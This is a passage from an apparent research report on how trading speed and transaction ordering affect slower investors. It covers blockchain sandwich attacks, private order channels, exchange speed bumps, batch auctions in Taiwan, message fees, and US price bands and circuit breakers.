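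| Bot sells its 990 tokens for $1,040 | 101,960 | 98,077 |

The user receives 38 fewer tokens than she would have without the bot, and the bot makes $40. Traders call this a sandwich attack. If the bot had bought much more, her trade would have failed, so the bot can use her tolerance to work out how much it can take.

In May 2025, a user paid 0.83 ether (Ethereum's currency), or about $1,970, for a token called RATO. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that a bot's sandwich attack left the user with about 6 per cent fewer tokens. The bot took in $128 more than it had spent on RATO but kept only $4.32, because most of the difference went to the block builder in fees.

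Bots that spot the same victim bid against each other for position, and their bids use up most of the profit. In October 2024, bots carried out 124,946 sandwich attacks on Ethereum. They kept about $337,000 after costs and paid about $7.9 million in fees on their closing trades. While investors' money in the sniping model ends up with the makers of cables and chips, here it goes to the few firms that control the order of transactions. Three builders assembled 86 per cent of blocks between January 2024 and April 2025.

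### What users lose

Mancino (2026), in *SoK*, traces the idea to a Reddit warning from August 2014, almost a year before Ethereum opened. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) gave the first full account in *Flash Boys 2.0*, where they recorded bots outbidding each other for priority. In one contest, two bots raised the fee on offer by about 15 per cent in less than a tenth of a second.

Some of the bots' profits came from other traders' mistakes. In November 2018 a trader offered about ten times the market price for an obscure token, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token elsewhere and sold it to the trader within a single transaction. Daian and colleagues counted at least $6 million of revenue from riskless trades of this general kind. They called the profit available from choosing the order of transactions "miner extractable value", and warned that miners might rewrite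 recent blocks to capture it.

*Don't Let MEV Slip* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 2023) measures the total cost users paid to trade. It was written partly at the company behind the exchange Uniswap and covers 534,198 trades from January to August 2023. It compares the price each user was quoted with the price they received. The difference, called slippage, made up 30 per cent of the cost of trades between ether and USDC, a token designed to be worth a dollar, and 8 per cent of the cost of trades between ether and PEPE, a joke token.

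These percentages are upper limits on the share due to reordering, because other users' ordinary trades also cause slippage. Slippage was highest for large orders. Ether-USDC trades under $1,000 cost 250 basis points on average, almost all of it the network's processing fee, and had no measurable slippage. Trades above $100,000 cost 24 basis points, of which 11 were slippage. Each additional million dollars in an order added about 14 basis points of slippage, of which Adams and colleagues attribute about 12 to hostile trades.

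The most recent study, *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), found 1.79 million sandwich attacks on orders in Ethereum's public queue between July 2023 and June 2026. Only 195 bots carried them out, and one bot was responsible for 55 per cent. Attacks per day fell sharply over the three years, while the public queue's share of users' trades fell from 60 per cent to less than 20 per cent.

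### Sending orders privately

A user's wallet can avoid the public queue by sending an order directly to block builders. Flashbots, an early private channel, mainly shifted profit to large miners. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) found that these miners earned more than twice as much after they joined it, while everyone else's share shrank.

Private channels initially protected ordinary users well. Among nearly 17,000 private trades in 2023, Adams and colleagues found only 15 that had lost more than $5 to apparently hostile trades, and none of those losses came from an obvious sandwich attack.

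It is less clear that victims choose this protection because they notice their losses. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, followed 36,205 users after a first attack in the public queue. Within 60 days, 37 per cent had begun to use private channels, and the figure rose to 54 per cent after a seventh attack. They interpret this as learning. But the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 32 to 50 per cent during the four-month study, so many victims might have switched anyway, for instance because their wallet's default setting changed. Many traded again on the day of the attack, which suggests they hadn't noticed it, even though the blockchain's public record showed what the bot had done.

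Private channels also leak. Heimbach and colleagues looked for sandwich attacks on six blockchains that offer some protection against them:

| Blockchain | Protection | Attacks in three years | Bots' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Private channels to block builders | 30,607 | $255,000 |
| Tron | Public queue, first come, first served | 38,567 | $643,000 |
| Base | Only the operator sees the queue | 1,889 | $2,400 |
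| Solana | Orders go only to the next few validators | 28.0 million | $345 million |
| Arbitrum | Only the operator sees the queue | None | None |
| Monad (since November 2025) | Orders go only to the next few validators | None | None |

On Ethereum, private orders suffered less than 2 per cent as many attacks as public ones, although most trades had become private by the end. Private submission therefore probably reduced users' losses there. A single operator seems to have run all seven bots that specialised in attacking private orders. About 63 per cent of the orders they attacked had passed through services that show pending trades to selected bots. The selected bots are allowed to trade after the user but not before, and they return part of their profit. One service hides some details of each order and another mixes real orders with decoys, but a bot that watches both can match the two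 feeds to identify the real orders.

Tron's rule is similar to a stock exchange's, and its bots probably win by getting their orders to the computer that assembles the block before the user's order arrives.

Attackers on Solana have adapted to attempts to stop them. Until March 2024, widely used software from the company Jito let bots watch some pending orders, and attacks reached 125,000 a day. Attacks dropped when Jito closed this feed, but still averaged 46,000 a day between June 2024 and February 2025. Large investors then withdrew their backing from validators they suspected of helping the bots. Attacks fell to about 20,000 a day, and the victims were increasingly customers of a few trading apps. Since spring 2025, users of one app, Axiom, have made up more than 37 per cent of victims, at least 13 times the app's share of trading. Almost all their orders carried a marker meant to prevent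 such attacks, but it worked on only one of the routes an order can take to a validator. Heimbach and colleagues can't tell whether the apps leak orders or their users just prefer obscure tokens, which are easier to attack. If the apps do leak orders, the agents these users rely on to trade are causing them to lose money.

Traders with predictable routines can be exploited even when their orders are hidden. On Base, three accounts sold similar amounts of ether about every two minutes, more than 230 times, each time for a different token. A bot exploited this pattern by buying each token just beforehand, apparently without seeing the orders. It earned only $206 before fees, and about half of its attempts failed. Other apparent attacks on blockchains of this type may be accidental. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that most apparent sandwich trades there were by-products of bots'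 other activity, with typical profits close to zero.

### Clearing orders at one price

An Ethereum block is a kind of batch, because it collects 12 seconds' worth of orders. But as Aldridge points out, a block builder controls each batch. Orders in the block still execute one after another at different prices, which makes a sandwich possible. Some blockchain exchanges, such as CoW Protocol, instead use batch auctions like those Budish and colleagues proposed for stock exchanges.

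If both of the bot's trades were in the user's batch, they would cancel out and the bot would gain nothing. But it could still profit by buying in her batch and selling in the next. In the example above, if she and the bot bought at the same price, she would receive 1,942 tokens and the bot would make about $20 instead of $40. To prevent this, the exchange also has to hide her order until the batch clears. Randomly shuffling the orders in a block wouldn't be enough either, because, as Adams and colleagues note, a bot can program its trade to cancel itself if it lands in a bad position.

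Nobody has yet shown convincingly that batches reduce users' losses in practice. The measurements above don't compare users of batch exchanges with similar users elsewhere. The firms that calculate each batch's price could also keep some of what the bots used to take, unless competition forces them to pass it on to users.

### Selling priority openly

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, began auctioning priority in April 2025 under a system called Timeboost. Firms submit sealed bids for each minute, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. For that minute, the winner's transactions skip a 200-millisecond delay that applies to everyone else's. The money goes to the organisation that governs Arbitrum.

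*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) reports that three firms won 99.74 per cent of the auctions in the first year. They used the priority they won mainly to trade against pools whose prices hadn't yet followed a jump on an exchange such as Binance. The people who own a pool's assets lose money on these trades and need higher fees to make up for it, so other users of the pool probably bear part of the loss.

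The auctions raised about $7.1 million in the first year. The three firms paid Arbitrum about 44 per cent of the measured profits from this kind of arbitrage. These payments shrank after February 2026, when one of the firms, Kairos, began to win about 91 per cent of auctions and resell access to the other two. Those two no longer had to bid against Kairos as often, and the average price of a minute fell from between $10 and $30 to less than $6. Bidders have to pay before they know whether prices will move, and *TimeBoost* (2025) found that bids did not reliably predict the profit available in any particular minute.

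Messias and Torres don't measure ordinary users' losses. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich bots on Arbitrum before or after the auctions began, so the auctions can't have reduced losses from them. The auctions didn't end wasteful racing either, since about 30 per cent of priority transactions failed.

### Stock markets and marketplaces for AI agents

A sandwich bot reacts to one person's order after reading its size and the worst price she will accept, whereas a firm that snipes a stale quote reacts to news. The bot may not need to be faster than she is, because it can pay for an earlier place in the queue. Her loss in the example was 2 per cent, or 200 basis points, compared with about half a basis point for speed races in London. It also fell on her alone, as a loss in bargaining does, whereas the cost of sniping is spread across all investors. Stock exchanges and brokers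 can face penalties if they help anyone to trade this way. In the nearest legal equivalent, a fast firm sees the first pieces of a fund's order and guesses that more buying will follow.

A new marketplace for AI agents may begin with no rule against trading ahead. Suppose an assistant tells a booking platform that it can pay up to $300 for a room listed at $250. If the platform lets other agents read the request, or sells them the right to go first, one of them could book the room and offer it to the assistant for $299. An assistant that makes the same booking every month could lose money this way even if its messages were secret, because other agents could predict the booking.

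Such attacks would be harder where one company runs the marketplace and customers can complain to it or sue. They also depend on quick resale. A bot can resell a token within seconds, but not a plane ticket in a passenger's name.

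## Evaluations of rules that reduce the value of speed

Exchanges and regulators can make speed less profitable without banning it. They can delay orders briefly, collect them into batches, or charge for the messages that fast trading depends on. These rules don't automatically help slower investors. A market maker uses speed to cancel its own stale quotes as well as to snipe other traders' quotes, and if cancelling becomes harder or more expensive, the spread may widen.

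### An equal delay for everyone

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a long coil of fibre-optic cable. Aldridge describes the delay as a response to the same speed race that batch auctions are meant to stop.

An equal delay does not by itself prevent sniping. In the invented example from the beginning, the rival's order reached the exchange five microseconds before the market maker's cancellation. If the cable delays both messages by 350 microseconds, the order still arrives first.

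The delay helps only when the exchange changes an order's price. Instead of a fixed price, many orders on IEX carry an instruction, such as to trade at the midpoint of the best prices on all US exchanges. IEX calculates that midpoint from data that doesn't pass through the coil. Suppose the best prices elsewhere are $50.00 and $50.02, and a pension fund is offering 300 shares on IEX at the midpoint, $50.01. The best prices then rise to $50.04 and $50.06, and a fast firm immediately sends IEX an order to buy at $50.01. While that order is in the coil, IEX receives the new prices and raises the fund's offer to $50.05, so the firm can't buy the fund's shares at the old price when its order arrives.

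The fund didn't need a fast broker, because the exchange reacted on its behalf. But IEX can react only to prices it has received. If the futures price jumps in Chicago and the fast firm's order gets through the coil before share prices change on other exchanges, the fund still sells at $50.01. An ordinary limit order at a fixed price gets no protection.

In 2020 the SEC let IEX offer limit orders that it reprices less generously when a formula predicts that the market is about to move. Citadel Securities challenged the decision in court and lost. This protection comes partly at the expense of people who want to trade immediately, since an offer they have seen may get worse before their order arrives. The overall savings for slower investors are hard to estimate because IEX handles a small part of US trading and brokers choose which orders to send there. The SEC's June 2026 proposal to stop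 protecting displayed quotes could make it easier for brokers to ignore IEX's prices.

### Delays for some orders only

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a more selective delay in September 2015. It held most orders for a random one to three milliseconds but exempted certain orders that could only post a quote. A market maker using these orders had at least a millisecond to cancel a stale quote before a sniper could reach it. In the sniping model, this would almost eliminate the part of the spread that covers losses to snipers, if several market makers competed.

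But a market maker can use the same millisecond to avoid a slow investor. Suppose a pension fund wants 1,000 shares, and the best offers are 500 shares on Alpha and 500 on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Its broker sends an order to each. The Toronto order trades at once, and a market maker on Alpha sees the trade, guesses that more buying is coming and cancels its offer while the fund's second order is still waiting. The fund has to pay more for the other 500 shares. The broker can't make the two orders arrive together by sending the Alpha order earlier, because the delay is random. Somebody who wants only 100 shares doesn't have this problem, because she needs only one exchange and has no earlier trade for a market maker to see.

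*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, 2017) found that after Alpha introduced the delay, its market makers suffered less adverse selection, but those on other Canadian exchanges suffered more, and immediate trades became more expensive across the market. This suggests that Alpha's market makers had learned to avoid large orders and leave them to competitors. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a Bank of Canada paper by Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), also found less adverse selection on Alpha, but no evidence that market-wide trading costs changed. Alpha had also begun to pay brokers for orders that traded immediately, so neither study's results can be attributed entirely to the delay. The studies indicate that Alpha's market makers benefited, but they don't show a general benefit for slower investors.

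In 2019 Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, began delaying orders that would trade immediately in options on some German and French shares. The case for protecting market makers is stronger in options than in shares. Hundreds of options may depend on the price of one share, so when that price jumps, a market maker has to cancel hundreds of quotes, while a sniper needs to catch only one. But the delay also lets a market maker back out of a trade after a client has committed to it, and clients can't do the same. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar delay that the exchange operator Cboe had proposed for one of its US exchanges, because Cboe hadn't shown that the delay would be fair to the traders whose orders it held back.

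### How a batch auction works on a stale offer

Suppose an exchange holds a batch auction every five seconds, and news raises the value of a share to $50.06 while a market maker and a pension fund are both offering shares at $50.02. The market maker can cancel at any time before the auction clears. A rival that is five microseconds faster than the market maker has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last five microseconds of an interval, and those moments make up one-millionth of the trading day.

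The pension fund's algorithm may be too slow to cancel even then, but it can still get a fair price if its opponents compete. Suppose the fund is offering 300 shares and two fast firms each bid for all of them. In an order book, whichever firm arrived first would pay $50.02. In a batch auction, the higher bidder gets the shares, so each firm has to bid close to $50.06, and the fund sells at about that price. With only one bidder, the fund could still sell far too cheaply.

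Batch auctions also have drawbacks. A trader who wants to buy immediately has to wait, and won't know until the auction clears whether the order has succeeded. Aldridge argues that batches also delay price formation, since nobody can observe a new trade between auctions. Long intervals make prices stale and very short ones bring back some of the sniping, so the best length is in between. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) cites other economists' estimates that the best frequency is a couple of auctions per second.

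In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's own model, a less obvious drawback arises when some investors have private information. In their example, converted here to dollars, a seller offers two shares, each apparently worth $50.00. Each order to buy one share is a sign that the shares are worth a cent more, and the seller is equally likely to receive one order or two. If the seller asks $50.01 for the first share and $50.02 for the second, it breaks even in both cases.

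But in a batch auction the seller can safely ask $50.015 for the first share. If two orders arrive, both shares sell at $50.02 as before. If only one arrives, the seller makes half a cent. A competitor could undercut this by offering another share at $50.012, which would gain it 0.2 cents if one order arrived. But if two arrived, the extra share would lower the clearing price to $50.015, and the competitor would lose half a cent on a share worth $50.02. It would lose money on average, so it stays out and investors pay the higher price. In a continuous order book, sellers can respond to each order before the next one comes.

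In the full model, trading in batches costs investors less when public news is the main danger to market makers, while continuous trading can cost less when trading is busy and private information is common. Eibelshäuser and Smetak suggest keeping batches but letting traders set prices that depend on how many more shares people want to buy than to sell. This removes the extra charge in their model.

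### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best test of batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which cleared orders about every five seconds throughout the day until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The exchange said it had been the only major market to run batch auctions all day, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The switch came during a sell-off that had erased $340 billion of market value in two weeks.

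If batches protect slower investors, those investors' costs should have risen after the switch. Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with South Korean companies of similar size, trading volume and volatility. For their main comparison, they used the three months before February 2020 and the three months after April 2020, leaving out the months between to avoid the worst of the pandemic's first shock.

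An auction has no continuously displayed spread, so they had to estimate one from the orders that remained after each auction. In one of their illustrations, buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and 50 more at 9.99, while sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00. Twenty shares trade at 10.00. Sellers still want 10.00 for the other 30 and the remaining buyers are bidding 9.99, which gives an estimated spread of 0.01. Averages for the 100 companies, in basis points, were:

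| Part of the spread | Before | After | Change relative to South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profit | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Whole spread paid by investors | 22.38 | about 23.5 | +5.1% |

The rise in adverse selection fits the sniping model. The fall in the other part of the spread offset much of that rise, perhaps because continuous trading attracted more market makers or let them sell unwanted shares sooner. In the least-traded third of the companies, the two effects cancelled out, so investors' costs didn't change.

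A 5.1 per cent increase in the whole spread adds about 0.57 basis points to the half-spread, or 29 cents on a $5,000 purchase. This is close to the half a basis point that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for speed races in London, although the two studies used quite different methods. It is much less than Taiwan's tax on share sales, which is 30 basis points, or $15 on a sale of the same size.

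Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about costs. The firm is a leading high-speed market maker and wholesaler, so it has a strong commercial interest in continuous trading. It compared Taiwan with Hong Kong in the year before and the year after the switch. The number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, and in the 30 most-traded companies it grew to four to five times its earlier level. Citadel Securities estimated that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year.

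The third study is *Frequent Batch Auctions vs. Continuous Trading* by Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026). As Aldridge summarises it, continuous trading made the shares of small and medium-sized companies easier to trade and their prices more efficient, and those shares rose in value. Continuous trading made little difference to the efficiency of large companies' prices. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

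### Why the Taiwan studies disagree

The choice of shares explains part of the conflict. Indriawan and colleagues studied only large companies, and costs rose most in the busiest of those shares. Lee and colleagues found the clearest benefits in smaller companies, where there is probably less sniping to prevent. The two results are consistent if batch auctions are most useful in busy shares. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that a 2020 draft by Riccò and Wang also found lower spreads under batch auctions.

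Citadel Securities' estimate of savings is harder to reconcile with the rest. It used the volatility of prices over two minutes as a substitute for the spread. Volatility fell from 0.0147 to 0.0139 per cent, or by less than a tenth of a basis point, and Citadel Securities multiplied this fall by a year's trading to get its lower estimate of the savings. But 0.0147 per cent is about 1.5 basis points, whereas Indriawan and colleagues put the average spread above 22, so the substitute seems to measure something else. Volatility also depends on the news, and the year after March 2020 was unusual.

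The figures for shares on offer are more informative. Indriawan and colleagues counted only shares at the best price, which fell by about 3 per cent (a change that could be due to chance), while Citadel Securities also counted shares at the next four prices. Both could be right, in which case a small investor, who trades at the best price, might have paid slightly more after the switch, while a fund buying more shares than were offered at that price might have paid less.

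Neither Hong Kong nor South Korea shows exactly what would have happened in Taiwan without the switch. South Korea banned short selling in mid-March 2020 and kept the ban for more than a year. Such bans usually widen spreads, so the comparison with South Korea may understate how much costs rose in Taiwan. Citadel Securities' study covers two years, including the worst weeks of the pandemic, in which trading grew by 95 per cent in Taiwan and 80 per cent in Hong Kong. The study reports the difference between these rates, 15 per cent, as the increase in volume due to continuous trading. Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 instead gives an increase of about 8 per cent, not far from the 5.8 per cent that Indriawan and colleagues found.

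The results of Indriawan and colleagues also depend on the method. In their March 2021 draft, adverse selection before the switch was 10.84 basis points, more than twice the figure in the later version, and it rose by only 8 to 24 per cent after the switch. The draft measured how far prices had moved 30 seconds after each trade, while the later version used 15 seconds. Market makers' other costs and profits rose in the draft but fell in the later version. The whole spread rose in both, and in the draft it jumped on the day of the switch and stayed high. I therefore trust the finding that large companies' shares became slightly more expensive to trade, but not the precise estimate of how much sniping contributed.

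The larger losses among individuals matter most for people with weaker agents. Individuals lost more in the same smaller companies whose shares became easier to trade, so a narrower average spread doesn't guarantee that the slowest investors gain. Under continuous trading, someone who posts an order and goes back to work may lose to a faster trader at any moment. Individuals may also have traded more often once they could trade continuously, and so lost more without getting a worse price on each trade. Evaluations of a rule therefore need to track the results of particular groups of investors as well as market-wide costs.

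### Speed inside a batch

When buyers wanted more shares at the clearing price than sellers offered, Taiwan's exchange gave priority to the earliest orders, so traders still had a reason to hurry. The auctions Budish and colleagues proposed would instead divide the shares in proportion to the size of each order.

*Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume* (Tseng, 2024) shows that institutional investors still hurried, sending most of their new orders within a second after the exchange published the previous auction's results. About half of their messages in that second were cancellations. Individuals' orders arrived fairly evenly throughout the interval between auctions. Since Taiwan's batches didn't completely remove the advantage of speed, the effects of the 2020 switch may understate what the original proposal could achieve.

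Tseng also studied what happened when the exchange shortened the interval from 20 seconds to 15 in 2013 and from 10 to 5 at the end of 2014. After the second change, individuals' orders in large companies became less likely to trade in the next auction, although their chance of trading at some point in the day didn't clearly change. Individuals also bid more cautiously, while institutions bid more aggressively. But the combined risk of being sniped or missing a trade fell for individuals' limit orders. These findings are tentative because Tseng had no unaffected group of shares for comparison and relied mainly on the 15 trading days on each side of a change. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market as a whole worked better after the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. That is consistent with the idea that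 a batch should be just long enough to cover differences in speed.

Computers could make batches much shorter than five seconds. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2019) matched orders from a continuous market in one-second batches and got nearly the same trades and prices as the continuous market. This suggests that short batches would disrupt ordinary trading very little, although traders would send different orders if they knew about the batches.

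### Where batch auctions are still used

Taiwan's smallest investors still trade in batches. The exchange's standard unit is 1,000 shares, which for the chipmaker TSMC cost about $75,500 in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. Someone who wants a single share, at about $76, uses a separate market for smaller orders that clears every five seconds. The exchange has been considering shorter intervals, its chairman told the Taipei Times (2026) in May, and one proposal would cut them to one second, according to Taiwan News. Focus Taiwan reports that the exchange also plans to open this market at 9 a.m. from the end of 2026, instead of ten minutes after the main one.

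These investors don't necessarily get better prices than people who trade full units. The two markets have separate orders, so the same share can trade at different prices, and a smaller market may have fewer market makers. Comparing the cost of the same share in both would be a useful test.

In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading, and investors can choose between them. The auctions accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of trading in January 2019, according to Eibelshäuser and Smetak. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links them to lower adverse selection, although they did not make up for the harm that regulators' trading restrictions did to liquidity. A 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority, which Aldridge describes, found that 99.9 per cent of orders in the auctions took their price from elsewhere. An investor may avoid a speed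 race by using such an auction, but the price still comes from the continuous market, where firms are racing.

Exchanges have little commercial reason to replace continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues point out that exchanges earn fees on each trade, and sniping creates trades. Budish has argued that exchanges also profit from selling fast connections and data, which would lose much of their value in a batch auction. In 2021 the SEC allowed Cboe to add batch auctions to one of its smaller US exchanges, but Cboe planned to keep the continuous order book there. A batch auction that fast firms can avoid protects only the investors who choose to use it, and their brokers have to know when it would help.

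### Charges for messages and fast cancellations

High-frequency firms send many messages for every trade, so a charge per message costs them much more per trade than it costs a pension fund. If each message costs 0.01 cents, a market maker that sends 100 messages per trade pays one cent, while a fund whose algorithm sends five pays 0.05 cents. But the market maker can recover this charge by widening the spread, or reduce it by updating its quotes less often, which leaves them stale for longer.

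Canada's regulator introduced its message fee in 2012 to share out the cost of supervising the market. Malinova and colleagues found wider spreads and no gain for individuals, and Korajczyk and Murphy found savings only on orders above about $2 million. The fee therefore helped some large institutions but not ordinary savers who traded small amounts directly. Those institutions were slower than high-frequency firms but were not among the market's weakest participants.

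In 2013 Italy introduced a tax aimed more narrowly at speed. It charged 2 basis points on the value of orders that an algorithm changed or cancelled within half a second, but only on the number above 60 per cent of a trader's orders that day. A firm that sent 1,000 orders of €10,000 each and cancelled 700 of them within half a second would owe tax on the 100 orders above the limit of 600. Those orders are worth €1 million, so the tax would be €200. The law exempted some market making.

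The tax is poorly suited to preventing sniping, because a successful sniper's order trades and doesn't count as a cancellation, while a trader who withdraws a stale quote in time may have to pay. Its effect on slower investors is also hard to isolate, because Italy began to tax ordinary share purchases in the same year. The nearest evidence comes from a different charge, which the Italian stock exchange introduced in April 2012 for traders who sent many orders per trade. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, found that trading large amounts became more expensive after that charge.

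A fee in Norway did less harm. In 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging traders who sent more than 70 orders for each trade, but it designed the fee to spare orders that made it easier for others to trade. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) found that traders sent fewer orders per trade, while spreads, the number of shares on offer and volatility stayed about the same. The exchange had less traffic to handle, but trading didn't become cheaper for slower investors.

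### How the rules compare

The evidence on each rule's effects, especially on slower investors, is as follows:

| Rule | Harm addressed | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal delay, with the exchange repricing some orders (IEX) | Sniping of orders whose price follows other exchanges | Protects these orders from some stale prices; total saving unclear | Strong on how it works, weak on the amount |
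| Delay on some orders only (TSX Alpha) | Sniping of market makers | Less adverse selection on Alpha; costs across the market higher in one study and unchanged in another | Moderate, but conflicting on costs |
| Delay on immediate trades in options (Eurex) | Sniping of many related quotes at once | Effect on slower investors unclear | Weak |
| Five-second batch auctions (Taiwan) | Sniping and spending on speed | Ending them raised spreads by about 5% in large companies; smaller companies' shares became easier to trade, but individuals lost more in them | Moderate for large companies, weaker for small ones |
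| Charge per message (Canada) | Cost of supervising heavy message traffic | Spread 9% wider; very large orders became cheaper, small ones didn't | Moderate |
| Tax on fast changes and cancellations (Italy) | Very rapid changes to orders | No clear benefit to slower investors | Weak |
| Charge for many orders per trade (Oslo) | Excessive message traffic | Fewer orders per trade; trading costs about the same | Moderate |

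## Evaluations of rules that limit crashes and protect clients

Individual clients suffered their largest losses in crashes because their orders sold at whatever price was left, which had little to do with trading speed. In calmer markets, some brokers had little reason to look for a better price. Regulators have responded to crashes with limits on prices and checks on orders. They rely on legal duties, published statistics and rules on equal access to keep brokers and exchanges honest. Researchers have measured clear improvements from only a few of these rules, mainly the published statistics and a 2016 correction to the US price bands. The case for most of the others rests on how they work, because records don't show the losses that a rule prevented.

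### How a price band works

After the crash of May 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved too far too fast. These pauses, called circuit breakers, took effect only after somebody had already traded at a bad price. In 2013 the exchanges started to replace them with price bands, which block such trades.

Each band is centred on a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band extends 5 per cent either side for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for most other shares. (Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and the 5 per cent bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.) If the reference price of a large company is $50.00, its shares can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. The reference price changes when the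 average moves by at least 1 per cent. If the average falls to $49.00, the lower limit becomes $46.55. The price can therefore keep falling, but the band limits how quickly.

In the invented example set in August 2015, a saver's stop-loss order sold 200 shares of a fund at $70 when they were worth $94. Under today's rules, if the fund were heavily traded and opened at $85, its lower price limit would be $80.75, so nobody could sell to the bidders at $80 and $70. The saver's order would wait at $80.75. If no buyer took it within 15 seconds, trading would pause on every exchange for five minutes and then restart with an auction. That would give many traders time to work out that the fund is worth about $94 and compete for her shares. They don't have to bid, though, so she could still get a poor price.

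Most interruptions are much shorter. Prices hit a limit 97,195 times in 2025, and about 11 per cent of those hits led to a five-minute pause. The price bands that set these limits apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., although US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading in December 2026. In May, the committee that runs the bands said it would soon propose a version for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., when few people are watching the market.

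### A flaw that the crash of August 2015 exposed

During the day, the bands stop a $40 share from selling for a cent. It is less clear whether they work better than the pauses they replaced. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a study by SEC staff, found no overall fall in cancelled trades. This is a rough measure, because the data don't show which trades the exchanges cancelled for having absurd prices. Pauses became rarer in large companies' shares and more common in smaller ones. After a pause, prices tended to return to the range allowed before it, which suggests that a brief shortage of orders, not news, caused many of the pauses.

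On 24 August 2015 the bands themselves caused problems. If a fund didn't trade in the opening auction, its first reference price was the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Suppose the fund worth $94 had a best bid of $70 and a best offer of $100. The midpoint would be $85, and because the band early in the day was 10 per cent wide on each side, the upper limit would be $93.50. A buyer couldn't pay the full $94, and her bid could trigger a halt just as the price was recovering.

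The day's many halts also had other causes. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that funds paused when trading surged while other traders withdrew their bids and offers. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. A saver who chose a fund because it tracked the whole market was therefore more exposed to pauses than one who chose an obscure fund.

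In July 2016 the exchanges began to set price bands from the previous day's closing price when a fund or share had no opening trade. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that the number of pauses fell by more than 75 per cent. Part of this gain was only apparent because, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017), some pauses gave way to long periods in which the best bid or the best offer lay outside the band and nobody could trade against it. These periods mostly affected small, rarely traded securities.

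### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

The United States also halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Suppose the index is down 6 per cent, and a fund has borrowed money to buy shares. Without halts, it could wait and sell only if prices fell further. But a halt might stop it from selling while its losses grow, so it sells now. Its sale brings the halt closer and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

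A circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they approach the threshold for a halt, which is known as the magnet effect. Anyone who buys just before a halt has to hold the shares through it, and demands a lower price for taking that risk. Subrahmanyam (1994) made an early version of this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) developed it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* by modelling the same market with and without a circuit breaker.

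Chen and colleagues then studied trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that as the market got closer to a halt, trading increased, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, and further sharp falls became more likely. These findings fit the model, but they can't show how much of the effect came from the halt rule, because the market gets that close to a halt only when the news is frightening, and such news makes prices volatile anyway.

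At the start of 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when an index of 300 large companies moved by 5 per cent, and a halt for the rest of the day at 7 per cent. The rule closed the market on 4 and 7 January. DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports that on 7 January the index reached the 7 per cent limit within a minute of trading resuming after the first halt. Investors had good reason to sell quickly, because a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling for the rest of the day.

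The regulator suspended the rule that evening. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman says the rule was not the main cause of the slump but did more harm than good. Two days in one anxious market are weak evidence about circuit breakers in general, but stronger evidence against setting two thresholds so close together.

Halts may also have benefits that a study of only the halted market would miss. In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) concluded that suspending trading in one share may not improve trading in that share, but helps stop trouble from spreading to others when the market is falling. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body whose members designed and operate the US halts, judged them effective, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility*.

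A halt gives an investor with a slow agent more time, but the investor may not get a fair price when trading resumes. Winkelmann (2025) studied halts in S&P 500 futures that followed economic news and found that prices systematically overshot afterwards. An investor who trades as soon as the market reopens may therefore do worse than one who waits. Chen advises regulators to set thresholds well outside a market's normal movements and to consider signs that trading has broken down, not just the size of the fall. US halts took effect four times in ten days in March 2020, and Chen saw no obvious signs of a breakdown beforehand.

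### Cancelling bad trades and blocking bad orders

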